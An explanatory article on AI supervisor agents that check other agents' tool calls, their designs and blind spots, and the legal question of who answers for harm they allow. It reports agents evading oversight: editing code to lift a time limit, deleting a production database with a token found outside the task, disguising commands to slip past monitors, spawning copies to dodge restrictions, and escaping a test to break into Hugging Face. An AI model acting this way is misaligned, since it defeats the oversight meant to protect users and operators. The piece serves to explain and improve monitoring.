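# Supervisor agents that monitor other AI agents, and who is responsible for the harm they let through

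## What a supervisor agent is, and why responsibility becomes hard to place

A supervisor agent is an AI system that checks what other AI agents do and can allow, block or report their actions, or escalate them to a person for a decision. Companies use supervisor agents because AI agents now work faster, and on more things at once, than people can review. When a supervisor agent lets a harmful action through, several companies and people have usually played some part in it, and lawyers, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about which of them should be held responsible for the harm.

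### Task agents, tool calls and supervisors

Supervisor agents monitor task agents, which carry out work through actions such as running commands, moving files and sending messages. A task agent typically combines a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with software that lets the model act on other computer systems. Each request a task agent makes to act on something outside itself, such as a command to delete a folder, is a tool call.

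Users leave more to a task agent than to ordinary software. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that the user supplies a goal and the agent decides how to reach it. Users therefore delegate discretion as well as action. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran over a time limit set by the testers, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

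*NEXUS* (2026), which presents a monitor for task agents, gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends the contents to an outside location. Someone who read only the agent's written answers could easily miss this, because the harm is in the tool calls. A supervisor agent therefore has to check those calls, and it can prevent the harm only if it checks them before they run.

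Supervisor agents differ in the verdicts they can return on another agent's action. Many earlier systems had only two. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes three: execute the action, ask a person, or refuse. The option to ask matters for responsibility because, unlike refusing, it brings a person into the decision.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI gave its coding agent a separate reviewer instead of just instructing the agent to be careful. Training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run. Such checks are now routine in commercial products. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions of the company's coding tool on its main individual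 and team plans have started with one switched on by default since 14 August 2026.

Software companies also use the word "supervisor" for an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents and need not check whether their actions are safe. A company that buys an orchestrator under that name may therefore get no safety check. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a "supervisor agent" that breaks a request into parts, hands the parts to specialised agents and combines their results. The product described in Databricks' *Agent Bricks Supervisor Agent is Now GA* (2026) does much the same. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) separates orchestration from safety checking in its picture of a typical system, where an orchestrator passes work down to teams of agents while separate supporting agents handle safety, security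 and compliance.

### From a 2023 proposal to a product category

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, written by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2023, suggests that the user, or the company operating the agent, set up a second "monitoring" AI, because people may not have time to read through the logs of everything an agent has done. The monitor would review the agent's reasoning and actions and check them against the user's goals. It could be a simple classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) or a language model that reasons at length. Either would work faster and at lower cost than human reviewers could.

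The same researchers acknowledged drawbacks. Monitoring can double the computing bill if the same model serves as both agent and monitor, and more than double it if the monitor also reasons at length. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent, and companies competing on price have a reason to skimp on monitoring. Monitoring also involves collecting records of what users do, which raises privacy concerns.

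The monitor can also fail for the same reason as the agent. A malicious instruction hidden in a document might hijack the task agent, and then the monitor when it reads the same text, so no one learns of the incident. Shavit and colleagues left open how anyone could verify that a monitor catches mistakes, particularly when the monitor and the agent have had similar training. They also left open which kinds of human oversight would still be useful once an AI was doing the monitoring.

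Two years later there was a market for supervisor agents, and Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, used the term "guardian agents" for "AI-based technologies designed to support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI". It divided them into reviewers, which check AI-generated content; monitors, which track actions so that a person or another AI can follow up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions while the agent is running. The category is somewhat wider than supervisor agents, since a guardian agent may check only the accuracy of a text.

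By February 2026 Gartner was advising that guardian agents need oversight of their own, including tamper-proof logs of what they do. "Without such independent safeguards, supervisory agents could inadvertently introduce new errors," its analysts wrote in a market guide quoted by IT Brew, a trade publication. The worry was similar in 2023, but by 2026 customers were buying the products. Logs also matter for responsibility, because without a record of what the supervisor agent saw and decided, it will be hard to show afterwards why a harmful action went through.

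### Three kinds of responsibility

Responsibility for a harm can be legal, organisational or moral. Legal responsibility determines who has to pay compensation or face a sanction, organisational responsibility determines who must act on a problem and report it, and moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. These often fall on different people. When a delivery driver dents a parked car, the firm usually pays, a depot manager has to file the report, and how much blame the driver deserves may depend on how many hours the firm had asked for that week.

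A contract between the parties will often settle who bears a loss. Beyond contract, three legal ideas come up often in arguments about AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on harms from AI. Summaries by two law firms help explain the legal terms.

- Negligence is legal fault for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, it requires that someone owed a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and so caused harm that was foreseeable.
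- Strict liability is legal responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness, so that the maker of a defective product may have to pay however careful it was. English law has a rule of this kind for products, but as Burges Salmon notes, an AI system that is purely software probably falls outside it at present.
- Vicarious liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed, as an employer has for an employee. AI is not a legal person, so the Taskforce concludes, in the account that Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives, that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, though an employer can be for an employee who uses one negligently.

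American law may develop differently on the last point. Gabison and Xian, writing about the United States, treat vicarious liability for an AI agent's acts as a real possibility. They also discuss negligent supervision, in which a company is itself at fault for failing to take reasonable care to monitor or control those who act for it.

Organisational responsibility is easier to assign, since a company can name a person as responsible for an agent, but the assignment may not mean much. Passi and Singh recommend that companies assign oversight only together with the time, training, authority and expertise to make intervention meaningful. Without these, they argue, the people in charge become "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. They are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. The same person then bears both the organisational duty and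 the public blame, and neither has much to do with what that person could have done.

### An invented payroll case

In an invented case, a payroll company told a task agent to "clean up old files", and the agent deleted a client firm's records. A supervisor agent from another supplier had checked the deletion and allowed it because it treated the instruction as permission. Forty minutes later, an alert reached the named owner, the employee the payroll company had made accountable for the task agent, but the employee did not open it. The client firm lost $500,000.

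Each part of this example is realistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent searched the shared copy of the project for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic designed its supervisor agent to block deletions like that one. In most of the misses the company examined, the supervisor agent correctly identified the danger but wrongly accepted something in the session as the user's consent, much as the payroll supervisor did.

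On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, along with its backups (Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*). The agent had run into a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service. PocketOS had deployed the agent, but Cursor made it, Anthropic made the model it ran on, and Railway owned the storage.

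The payroll case has a similar spread of parties, plus the supplier of the supervisor agent.

| Party | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | Deployer: puts the agents to work in its own business | The wording of the instruction, the files the task agent could reach, any backups, the choice of both products, and the named owner's duties and workload |
| Developer | Builds the AI model or the task agent | How the agent handles a vague instruction, and whether it asks before deleting |
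| Supervisor supplier | Provides the supervisor agent | What the supervisor agent treats as permission, and what customers learn about how often it misses |
| Named owner | Employee accountable for the task agent | Whether and when to open the alert, which arrived after the deletion |
| Client firm | Suffers the loss | Its choice of payroll company, and any copies of its own |

The developer may be two companies, as at PocketOS, where one made the model and another made the agent. It can also be hard to separate the supplier's role from the deployer's. Anthropic fixes the rules its product uses to interpret a user's authorisation, but customers can edit the lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions. If the payroll company had loosened settings like these, it would be partly responsible for the supervisor's mistake. The invented facts do not establish whether it did, whether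 backups existed, or what else the named owner had to deal with that hour.

The two agents are missing from the table, although their decisions led directly to the loss. Neither has money to pay the client, or a job or licence to lose. If a payroll clerk had needed to click "approve" before the deletion, the clerk would have been both the safeguard and an obvious person to question afterwards. Anthropic describes its supervisor agent as a substitute for a human approver. It can do the clerk's checking, but it cannot be held responsible for the result.

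Shavit and colleagues illustrated the general difficulty in 2023 with an example in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company operating the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to give the agent spending power, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Since each party could have prevented the loss, each can arguably blame the others, and one may end up responsible for something it could not reasonably have stopped.

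The payroll case works the same way. The payroll company can tell its client that it paid for a safety check that failed. The supervisor's supplier can blame a careless instruction, and the developer can blame the payroll company's decision to give the agent access to client records. The named owner can say that the files had been gone for 40 minutes. If all these replies succeed, the client is left with a responsibility gap, a harm that no person or organisation has to answer for. Shavit and colleagues thought at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm from an agent, because otherwise nobody may have enough reason to prevent it. They did not strongly recommend which one.

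## How a supervisor agent decides whether to allow an action

Most of what a task agent does is harmless, and every check takes time and computing power. Suppliers therefore use fixed rules for the easy cases and a language model for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published descriptions of how their coding tools divide the work. The two designs differ in which actions reach the supervisor agent and in what information it has when it decides.

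### One tool call in auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Suppose the payroll company had used it. An employee asks the task agent to "clean up old files", and the agent writes a command to delete a folder that holds a client's records.

Ordinary software first checks the command against fixed rules, without using AI. Anthropic lets customers write rules that block a type of action, require a person's approval for it, or allow it. The rules that block or require approval apply first. An allowlist then lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any commands the customer has allowed. Auto mode ignores the customer's broadest permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic explains that these permissions would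 let the commands most capable of causing damage skip the classifier.

Auto mode also exempts edits to files inside the project folder. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which stores earlier versions of each file, so they can review and undo the agent's changes. A folder of payroll records may have no such history. If the agent had overwritten the records with its file-editing tool instead of deleting them, auto mode could have allowed the change without sending it to the classifier, and the old contents might have been lost. The deletion, however, is a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and shell commands go to the classifier unless a rule has already decided whether to allow them.

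The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a single yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter passes an action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it answers. This second stage removes most of the filter's false alarms but also clears a few dangerous actions that the filter had caught. It cannot catch anything the filter missed, because it reviews only flagged actions.

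The classifier has to work out what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic instructs it to consider the command's effects beyond its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the contents of the script, and it treats a chain of linked commands as one action. By default, the classifier assumes that the user has not authorised anything the agent chose for itself.

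Some blocks are absolute, such as the one on sending private data to outsiders. An exception or a specific request from the user can lift the others. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the default blocks cover irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began, which includes the payroll deletion. A request lifts a block only if it describes the exact action. In Anthropic's example, which is close to the payroll case, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" (the project's store of code) does not authorise it to overwrite the repo's history. Under these rules the classifier should stop the payroll deletion. But the rules are in plain English and a language model has to apply them to each new action, so it can still mistake "clean up old files" for permission.

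### What the classifier can and cannot see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results that tools return, such as the contents of a file or a web page.

The agent's explanations could mislead the classifier. An agent might write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the classifier might accept it. Removing tool results defends against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack an agent. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the transfer without reading that instruction, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that one hidden instruction could hijack both the agent and its monitor, and removing tool results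 closes the most direct route to the monitor. A separate scanner reads tool results before they reach the task agent and attaches a warning to suspicious ones.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's text and the tool results to the classifier's input, but the classifier then did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because its input didn't include the requests.

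The drawback of this design is that the classifier often cannot determine where the agent got a detail. Anthropic's example is a computing job called "abc123". If the user never mentioned the job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. In the payroll case, the agent would probably have listed the folder's contents before deleting the folder. If the list showed that the client had changed the files the week before, the task agent would have had that information, but the classifier would have had only the instruction, the command and whatever could be inferred from the folder's name.

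Anthropic has since partly narrowed this blind spot. Some deletion commands identify their target only by a placeholder that an earlier result has filled in. The classifier now blocks such a command from force-deleting a whole folder until someone writes out the exact location. Anthropic also gives the classifier certain facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, whether there is any. These additions suit software projects, but a supervisor agent for payroll records would need other facts, such as whether a backup exists and when the client last used the files.

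### Handovers between agents, and the return to a person

A task agent can act as an orchestrator, passing part of a job to a sub-agent that works under its instructions. This makes the classifier's job harder, because the orchestrator's instruction appears in the sub-agent's session where the user's message would normally be. Suppose a user asked the orchestrator to "clean up old files", and it told the sub-agent to "delete the client folders from before 2024". The deletion would match the sub-agent's instructions exactly, even though no person had mentioned client folders.

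In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier checks the handover to a sub-agent while it can still compare the new instruction with the user's own words, and it can refuse the handover. The sub-agent's tool calls then go through the usual checks. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case the sub-agent read a planted instruction partway through, but at that stage the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

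When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user whether to allow the action, and it resumes if the user approves. If no user is present, the software ends the process instead. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. According to Anthropic, customers cannot change either limit.

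These limits catch an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions, but they don't prevent harm from a single wrong approval. The payroll supervisor allowed the deletion, so its count of blocks would have been zero. A customer who wants a person to review a certain kind of action has to write a rule that requires approval, and the rule can miss a command that is written slightly differently. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not match the same command with an option inserted after "git".

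### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review does a similar job in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it examines far fewer actions. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which folders the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles only requests to go beyond those limits, such as editing a file outside the permitted folders or opening a new website, and actions the sandbox already permits run without review.

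Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, people would have received 720 requests instead of 3. The proportions vary with the kind of work and the design of the sandbox. They also don't measure whether the reviewer's decisions were right.

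The safety of the 9,280 actions depended on where someone had drawn the sandbox's boundary. If the payroll company had included the client's records among the folders its agent could change, Auto-review would not have examined the deletion. Users can also weaken the sandbox by writing rules that let certain commands run outside it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had exempted every command beginning with "python", the kind of broad permission that auto mode ignores.

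When Auto-review examines a request, it has more information than Anthropic's classifier. OpenAI gives it the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only lookups, but rarely does. A reviewer with this information could have read the list of payroll files, but also a malicious instruction planted in one of them. Anthropic's tests support leaving tool results out, but they apply only to its own classifier and examples, so they do not show which design is better for other systems.

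The two products treat denials similarly. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the company's policy does not let users override that kind of block.

### Reviewing actions afterwards

Auto mode and Auto-review both act before a tool call runs, so they have to decide quickly, using only part of the record. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. A supervisor agent that reads the record afterwards has more time and can review a whole session.

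OpenAI described a system of this kind in March 2026. It covers 99.9 per cent of the company's internal coding traffic, and its main monitor was then GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. The system had caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It had not detected sabotage or scheming. A model that checks others like itself may share their blind spots. At OpenAI, several monitors, including older models, read each session.

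Review afterwards cannot prevent the first harm. A review thirty minutes later would have been too late to save the payroll files unless the company had a backup, but it might have stopped the agent before it reached the next client's folder. The two approaches can also work together. OpenAI (2026) describes running Codex with a sandbox, limits on network access and Auto-review in place beforehand. If security software later raises an alert about something Codex did, another AI agent reads the original request, the tool calls and the approval decisions. It gives its analysis to the security team, who judge whether the event was normal behaviour, an honest mistake or something more serious.

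### Estimating where an agent is heading

Some dangers build up over several steps that each look safe. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Turning on the stove and leaving the kitchen are each safe, but the robot must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A supervisor agent that checks one action at a time may find nothing to block until it is too late.

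ProbGuard instead estimates how likely the agent is to end up in an unsafe state. An expert first defines that state and reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then uses records of past runs to count how often the agent moved from each state to each other one. In one illustration, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on at the next step, a probability of about 17 per cent. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one.

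While the agent works, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. For instance, if the threshold is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.86, it would add a warning to the agent's instructions, which might lead the robot to turn off the stove before it leaves. ProbGuard can also halt the agent.

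In tests on simulated household tasks, the agent without ProbGuard behaved unsafely in about 41 per cent of cases and completed 59 per cent of its tasks. Halting it at the 0.9 threshold cut unsafe behaviour to under 3 per cent, but also cut task completion to about 10 per cent. Warnings at the same threshold left unsafe behaviour at 14 per cent and completion at 48 per cent. In a driving simulator, stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings in some scenarios, but the strictest also raised an alarm on every safe run.

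The method suits repetitive work. Wang and colleagues learned each household model from 30 recorded runs, but a formal guarantee of accuracy would have required between 530 and about 100,000. The Markov assumption also leaves out any history that the yes-or-no questions do not capture. A payroll company could ask whether files belong to a current client and whether a backup exists, but it would have to think of those questions in advance and record many runs of similar work.

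### When a block is worth the interruption

ProbGuard's threshold raises a question that every supervisor agent has to settle in some form: how likely does harm have to be before a block is worthwhile? Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the loss if it is, and *C* the cost of interrupting the work when the action was in fact harmless. Letting the action run has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking it costs *C* only when the action was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when

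*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If an interruption costs $5 and the possible loss is $20,000, the threshold is 5/20,005, so the supervisor agent should block any action with more than about one chance in 4,000 of causing the loss. With the payroll client's loss of $500,000, the threshold falls to about one in 100,000, so even a supervisor that estimated a 99.9 per cent chance that the deletion was harmless should have blocked it. For a mistake that costs $20 to undo, the threshold is one in five. This is roughly why auto mode allows recoverable edits and blocks irreversible deletions.

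Real systems cannot apply the rule exactly, because they do not have reliable values for *p*, *H* or *C*. Auto mode's fast filter gives a yes or no, not a probability. Even if it gave a probability, testing it would take an enormous number of examples. A risk of one in 4,000 would produce about ten harmful actions among 40,000 similar ones, and agents' actions are seldom similar enough to count that way. The size of the loss often depends on facts outside the record, such as whether there is a backup. The burden of an interruption may be close to nothing when the agent finds another route by itself, but it grows if people receive so many requests that they stop reading them.

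The loss may also fall on someone other than the company that sets the supervisor agent. The payroll company pays for every interruption, while the client bears the $500,000 loss unless a contract or the law shifts it. If the payroll company expected to lose only $20,000, it would tolerate about 25 times as much risk as the client's full loss would justify. Who pays for a failure can therefore affect how strictly a company sets its supervisor agent.

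### What the deployer chooses

In place of a calculated threshold, suppliers provide default rules, and deployers adjust them. A deployer has four main choices.

- Which actions the supervisor agent checks. In Codex this depends mostly on the sandbox. In Claude Code, Anthropic lets customers send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, including those their own rules would have allowed, in return for some delay.
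- What information it has. Customers can describe their trusted systems and sensitive data in ordinary sentences, so a payroll company could identify its client folders as sensitive. Mistakes here can be serious. A Claude Code customer that writes its own list of blocked actions and leaves out one marker discards the whole built-in list, and an individual user's exception can override some of the organisation's blocks.
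- Who supplies it. Anthropic and OpenAI provide the supervisor agent with the task agent. A company can instead buy one from another supplier, as the payroll company did, or adapt one itself. Auto-review's code is public, and Wang and colleagues needed about 200 to 250 lines of code to fit ProbGuard to each new kind of work.
- What happens after a block. The agent can try another way, stop, or wait for a person. If it waits, the deployer has to decide who receives the question. The deployer also decides whether to keep a record of the supervisor agent's approvals. In the payroll case that record matters more than any list of blocks, because the supervisor approved the deletion.

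## The view that the organisation using the agents should answer for them

The client firm dealt only with the payroll company, so it would probably sue that company. People who think the deployer should answer for the harm consider this the right result too. The payroll company chose the task, wrote the instruction, gave the agent access to the client's files and could have switched the agent off. It also kept whatever it saved by not paying a clerk. The developer and the supervisor's supplier sell to many customers and may never have heard of this client.

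### Control, benefit and incentives

The argument from control is mostly about access. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) points out that an agent may plan its own steps but gets its power to act from the people who supply its credentials, connect it to other systems and set its limits. PocketOS, the car rental platform, had given its coding agent explicit safety rules, but the agent broke them and was able to delete the database because it found an access token that allowed it to. A deployer can't be certain that an agent will follow an instruction not to delete a file, but it can be fairly confident that the agent won't delete the file if it has no means of doing so.

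*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent edit its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent combines the records of two different customers, and the team loses one customer's history. The developer shares the blame if the merging software was faulty, but the team chose to grant access without a review step and to use the instruction without testing it first.

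The argument from benefit concerns fairness to the client. Suppose a payroll clerk had carelessly deleted the records. Because employers are vicariously liable for their employees' negligence, the payroll company would have had to pay even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well. If the company owes nothing when an agent makes the same mistake, it has saved the clerk's wages and shed a risk, while the client, who had no say in the change, is worse off.

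Liability also affects which supervisor agents deployers buy. Suppose a payroll company can choose between a cheap one that costs $10,000 a year and lets through errors that cost its clients $30,000 a year on average, and an expensive one that costs $25,000 and lets through errors that cost them $5,000. The expensive one is better overall, with a total cost of $30,000 a year against $40,000. If the company does not have to pay for its clients' losses, it will buy the cheap one and save $15,000. If it does have to pay, it will buy the expensive one, provided it can tell which one prevents more losses.

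### Andrew Ferguson on agents as tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejected the idea that a company can explain harm by saying its agent acted on its own. Speaking at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" (quoted by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*). According to Brinsa, Ferguson also promised to keep opposing "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he runs the agency. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

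That last claim does not fit every case. The PocketOS agent acted against its written rules. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an open-source platform, to the surprise of the people who had created them. In both cases, however, people had set the goals and left the agents a way to do the damage. Ferguson's conclusion may still hold, but it would have to rest on who set the goal and the limits, because nobody told the agents to do these things.

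Ferguson may not have meant deployers. According to Hennis, Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had told Congress earlier that month that safety depends on making "the creators" liable. Hennis and Zweifel-Keegan both extend Ferguson's reasoning to businesses that deploy agents.

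Ferguson's earlier dissent in the FTC's 2024 case against Rytr, whose AI writing software could produce fake consumer reviews, gives their reading some support. As Brinsa explains, Ferguson thought that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. That test would leave more of the responsibility with customers. But Ferguson's remarks in Austin were not a rule, and no court decision supports them.

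### Tool, employee or representative

Lawmakers write laws for human beings to follow. *Law-Following AI* notes that an animal can act but cannot violate the law. Software is not a legal person either, so lawyers commonly treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, a summary that US courts often consult, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

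If the task agent is an instrument, the payroll company cannot shift the blame onto it, but the company is not automatically liable either. Someone who causes damage with a tool usually has to pay only if they were careless or had promised that the damage would not happen. Without such a promise, the client would have to prove that the company was careless in choosing, instructing or restricting the agent.

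Comparing the agent to an employee is attractive because vicarious liability would spare the client that task. The comparison is at most an analogy, because software cannot commit a legal wrong, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects it for English law. It can also help the deployer, because employers generally escape liability for acts unrelated to the employee's job, and a deployer could argue the same about an agent that did something far from its task.

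Agency law sets out when one person's acts count as another's. For example, if a shop authorises a buyer to order stock, the shop has to pay for what the buyer orders. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that these rules should be updated for AI step by step, because nobody can foresee enough of the complications to design a complete framework in advance. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an AI agent's conduct through agency law achieves the aims of proposals for AI personhood without making the AI a legal person.

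Some legal rules depend on what a person intended, and an AI agent may have no intentions in the legal sense. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose 2024 article Desai (2026) cites, call AI systems "risky agents without intentions". They argue that the law should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the use of AI. Under that standard, the payroll company could be held responsible even though nobody there meant to lose the records.

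### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer, Jake Moffatt, because of what its chatbot had told him. Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

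Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

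The payroll client is in much the same position as Moffatt. It dealt with one company and had no way of knowing which of that company's systems to distrust. But *Moffatt* is weak authority for a case like this. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. It found that the airline had been negligent, so it did not need to decide whether a careful company answers for its software. The dispute was also about a false statement that a customer relied on, and nobody asked the tribunal to divide the loss between the airline and a software supplier.

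### California's AB 316

California has written part of this reasoning into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that a claimant blames for harm. The bill added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, which bars these defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, gives cases of AI encouraging children to harm themselves as examples of the danger, but the law's wording is broad enough to cover a deleted file.

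The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes only one defence, so a defendant can still bring evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. Lawmakers clarified these exceptions in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The claimant still needs a legal basis, such as the general duty of ordinary care, which the California Legislature's analysis of the bill (2025) lists as existing law.

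If California law governed the payroll case, AB 316 would affect the company's possible arguments as follows.

| Payroll company's argument | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to delete the records | The company may not use this as a defence |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would treat current records as old files | The company may bring evidence of this |
| The supplier's supervisor agent should have blocked the deletion | The company may bring evidence of the supplier's fault |
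| The client should have kept copies | The company may bring evidence of the client's fault |

Courts may find it hard to distinguish the argument about foreseeability from the one the statute forbids, because "we could not have predicted what the agent would do" is close to "the agent did it by itself". A court could separate them by asking whether the company could have predicted this kind of harm. The company may not have been able to predict this particular deletion, but it could predict that an agent told to clean up files might delete the wrong ones.

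AB 316 does not divide responsibility among the developer, the modifier and the user. It would stop the developer and the supervisor supplier from blaming the AI's autonomy, just as it stops the payroll company. The statute therefore supports the view that some person or company must answer, but not specifically that the deployer must. California's general rules on shared fault help the client more, because they usually let a claimant collect the whole of a financial loss from any one defendant at fault, who can then pursue the others for their shares. The client could recover the full loss from the payroll company without first working out which supplier made which mistake.

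### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed sorting AI agents as medieval English law sorted animals. Weinstock explained the idea in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. The proposal classifies agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, meaning whether a person or organisation controls them and can answer for them. The examples below come from Weinstock's interview and Farrar's article.

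| Category | Danger | Is there an owner to answer for it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot; a New York City chatbot that gave businesses wrong legal advice |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Military AI; a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
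| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet, with no clear owner |

Weinstock says that an agent with access to money is much more dangerous than one without, and an agent that can destroy a client's payroll records probably belongs in the same class. It also has an obvious owner, so it is like a pit bull, both dangerous and clearly owned. The supervisor agent does not change that, because in Weinstock's account responsibility traces back to the person who started an agent, even if that agent creates another one. Tracing responsibility could become impossible in a system with thousands of layers of agents, where nobody can connect cause and effect, but the payroll company had two agents and knew what both were for.

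The proposal would also let other businesses protect themselves. A bank could turn away any agent that doesn't carry identification naming its owner, and an online shop could let agents browse but not buy. These measures would reduce the number of agents without owners, because such agents could do less.

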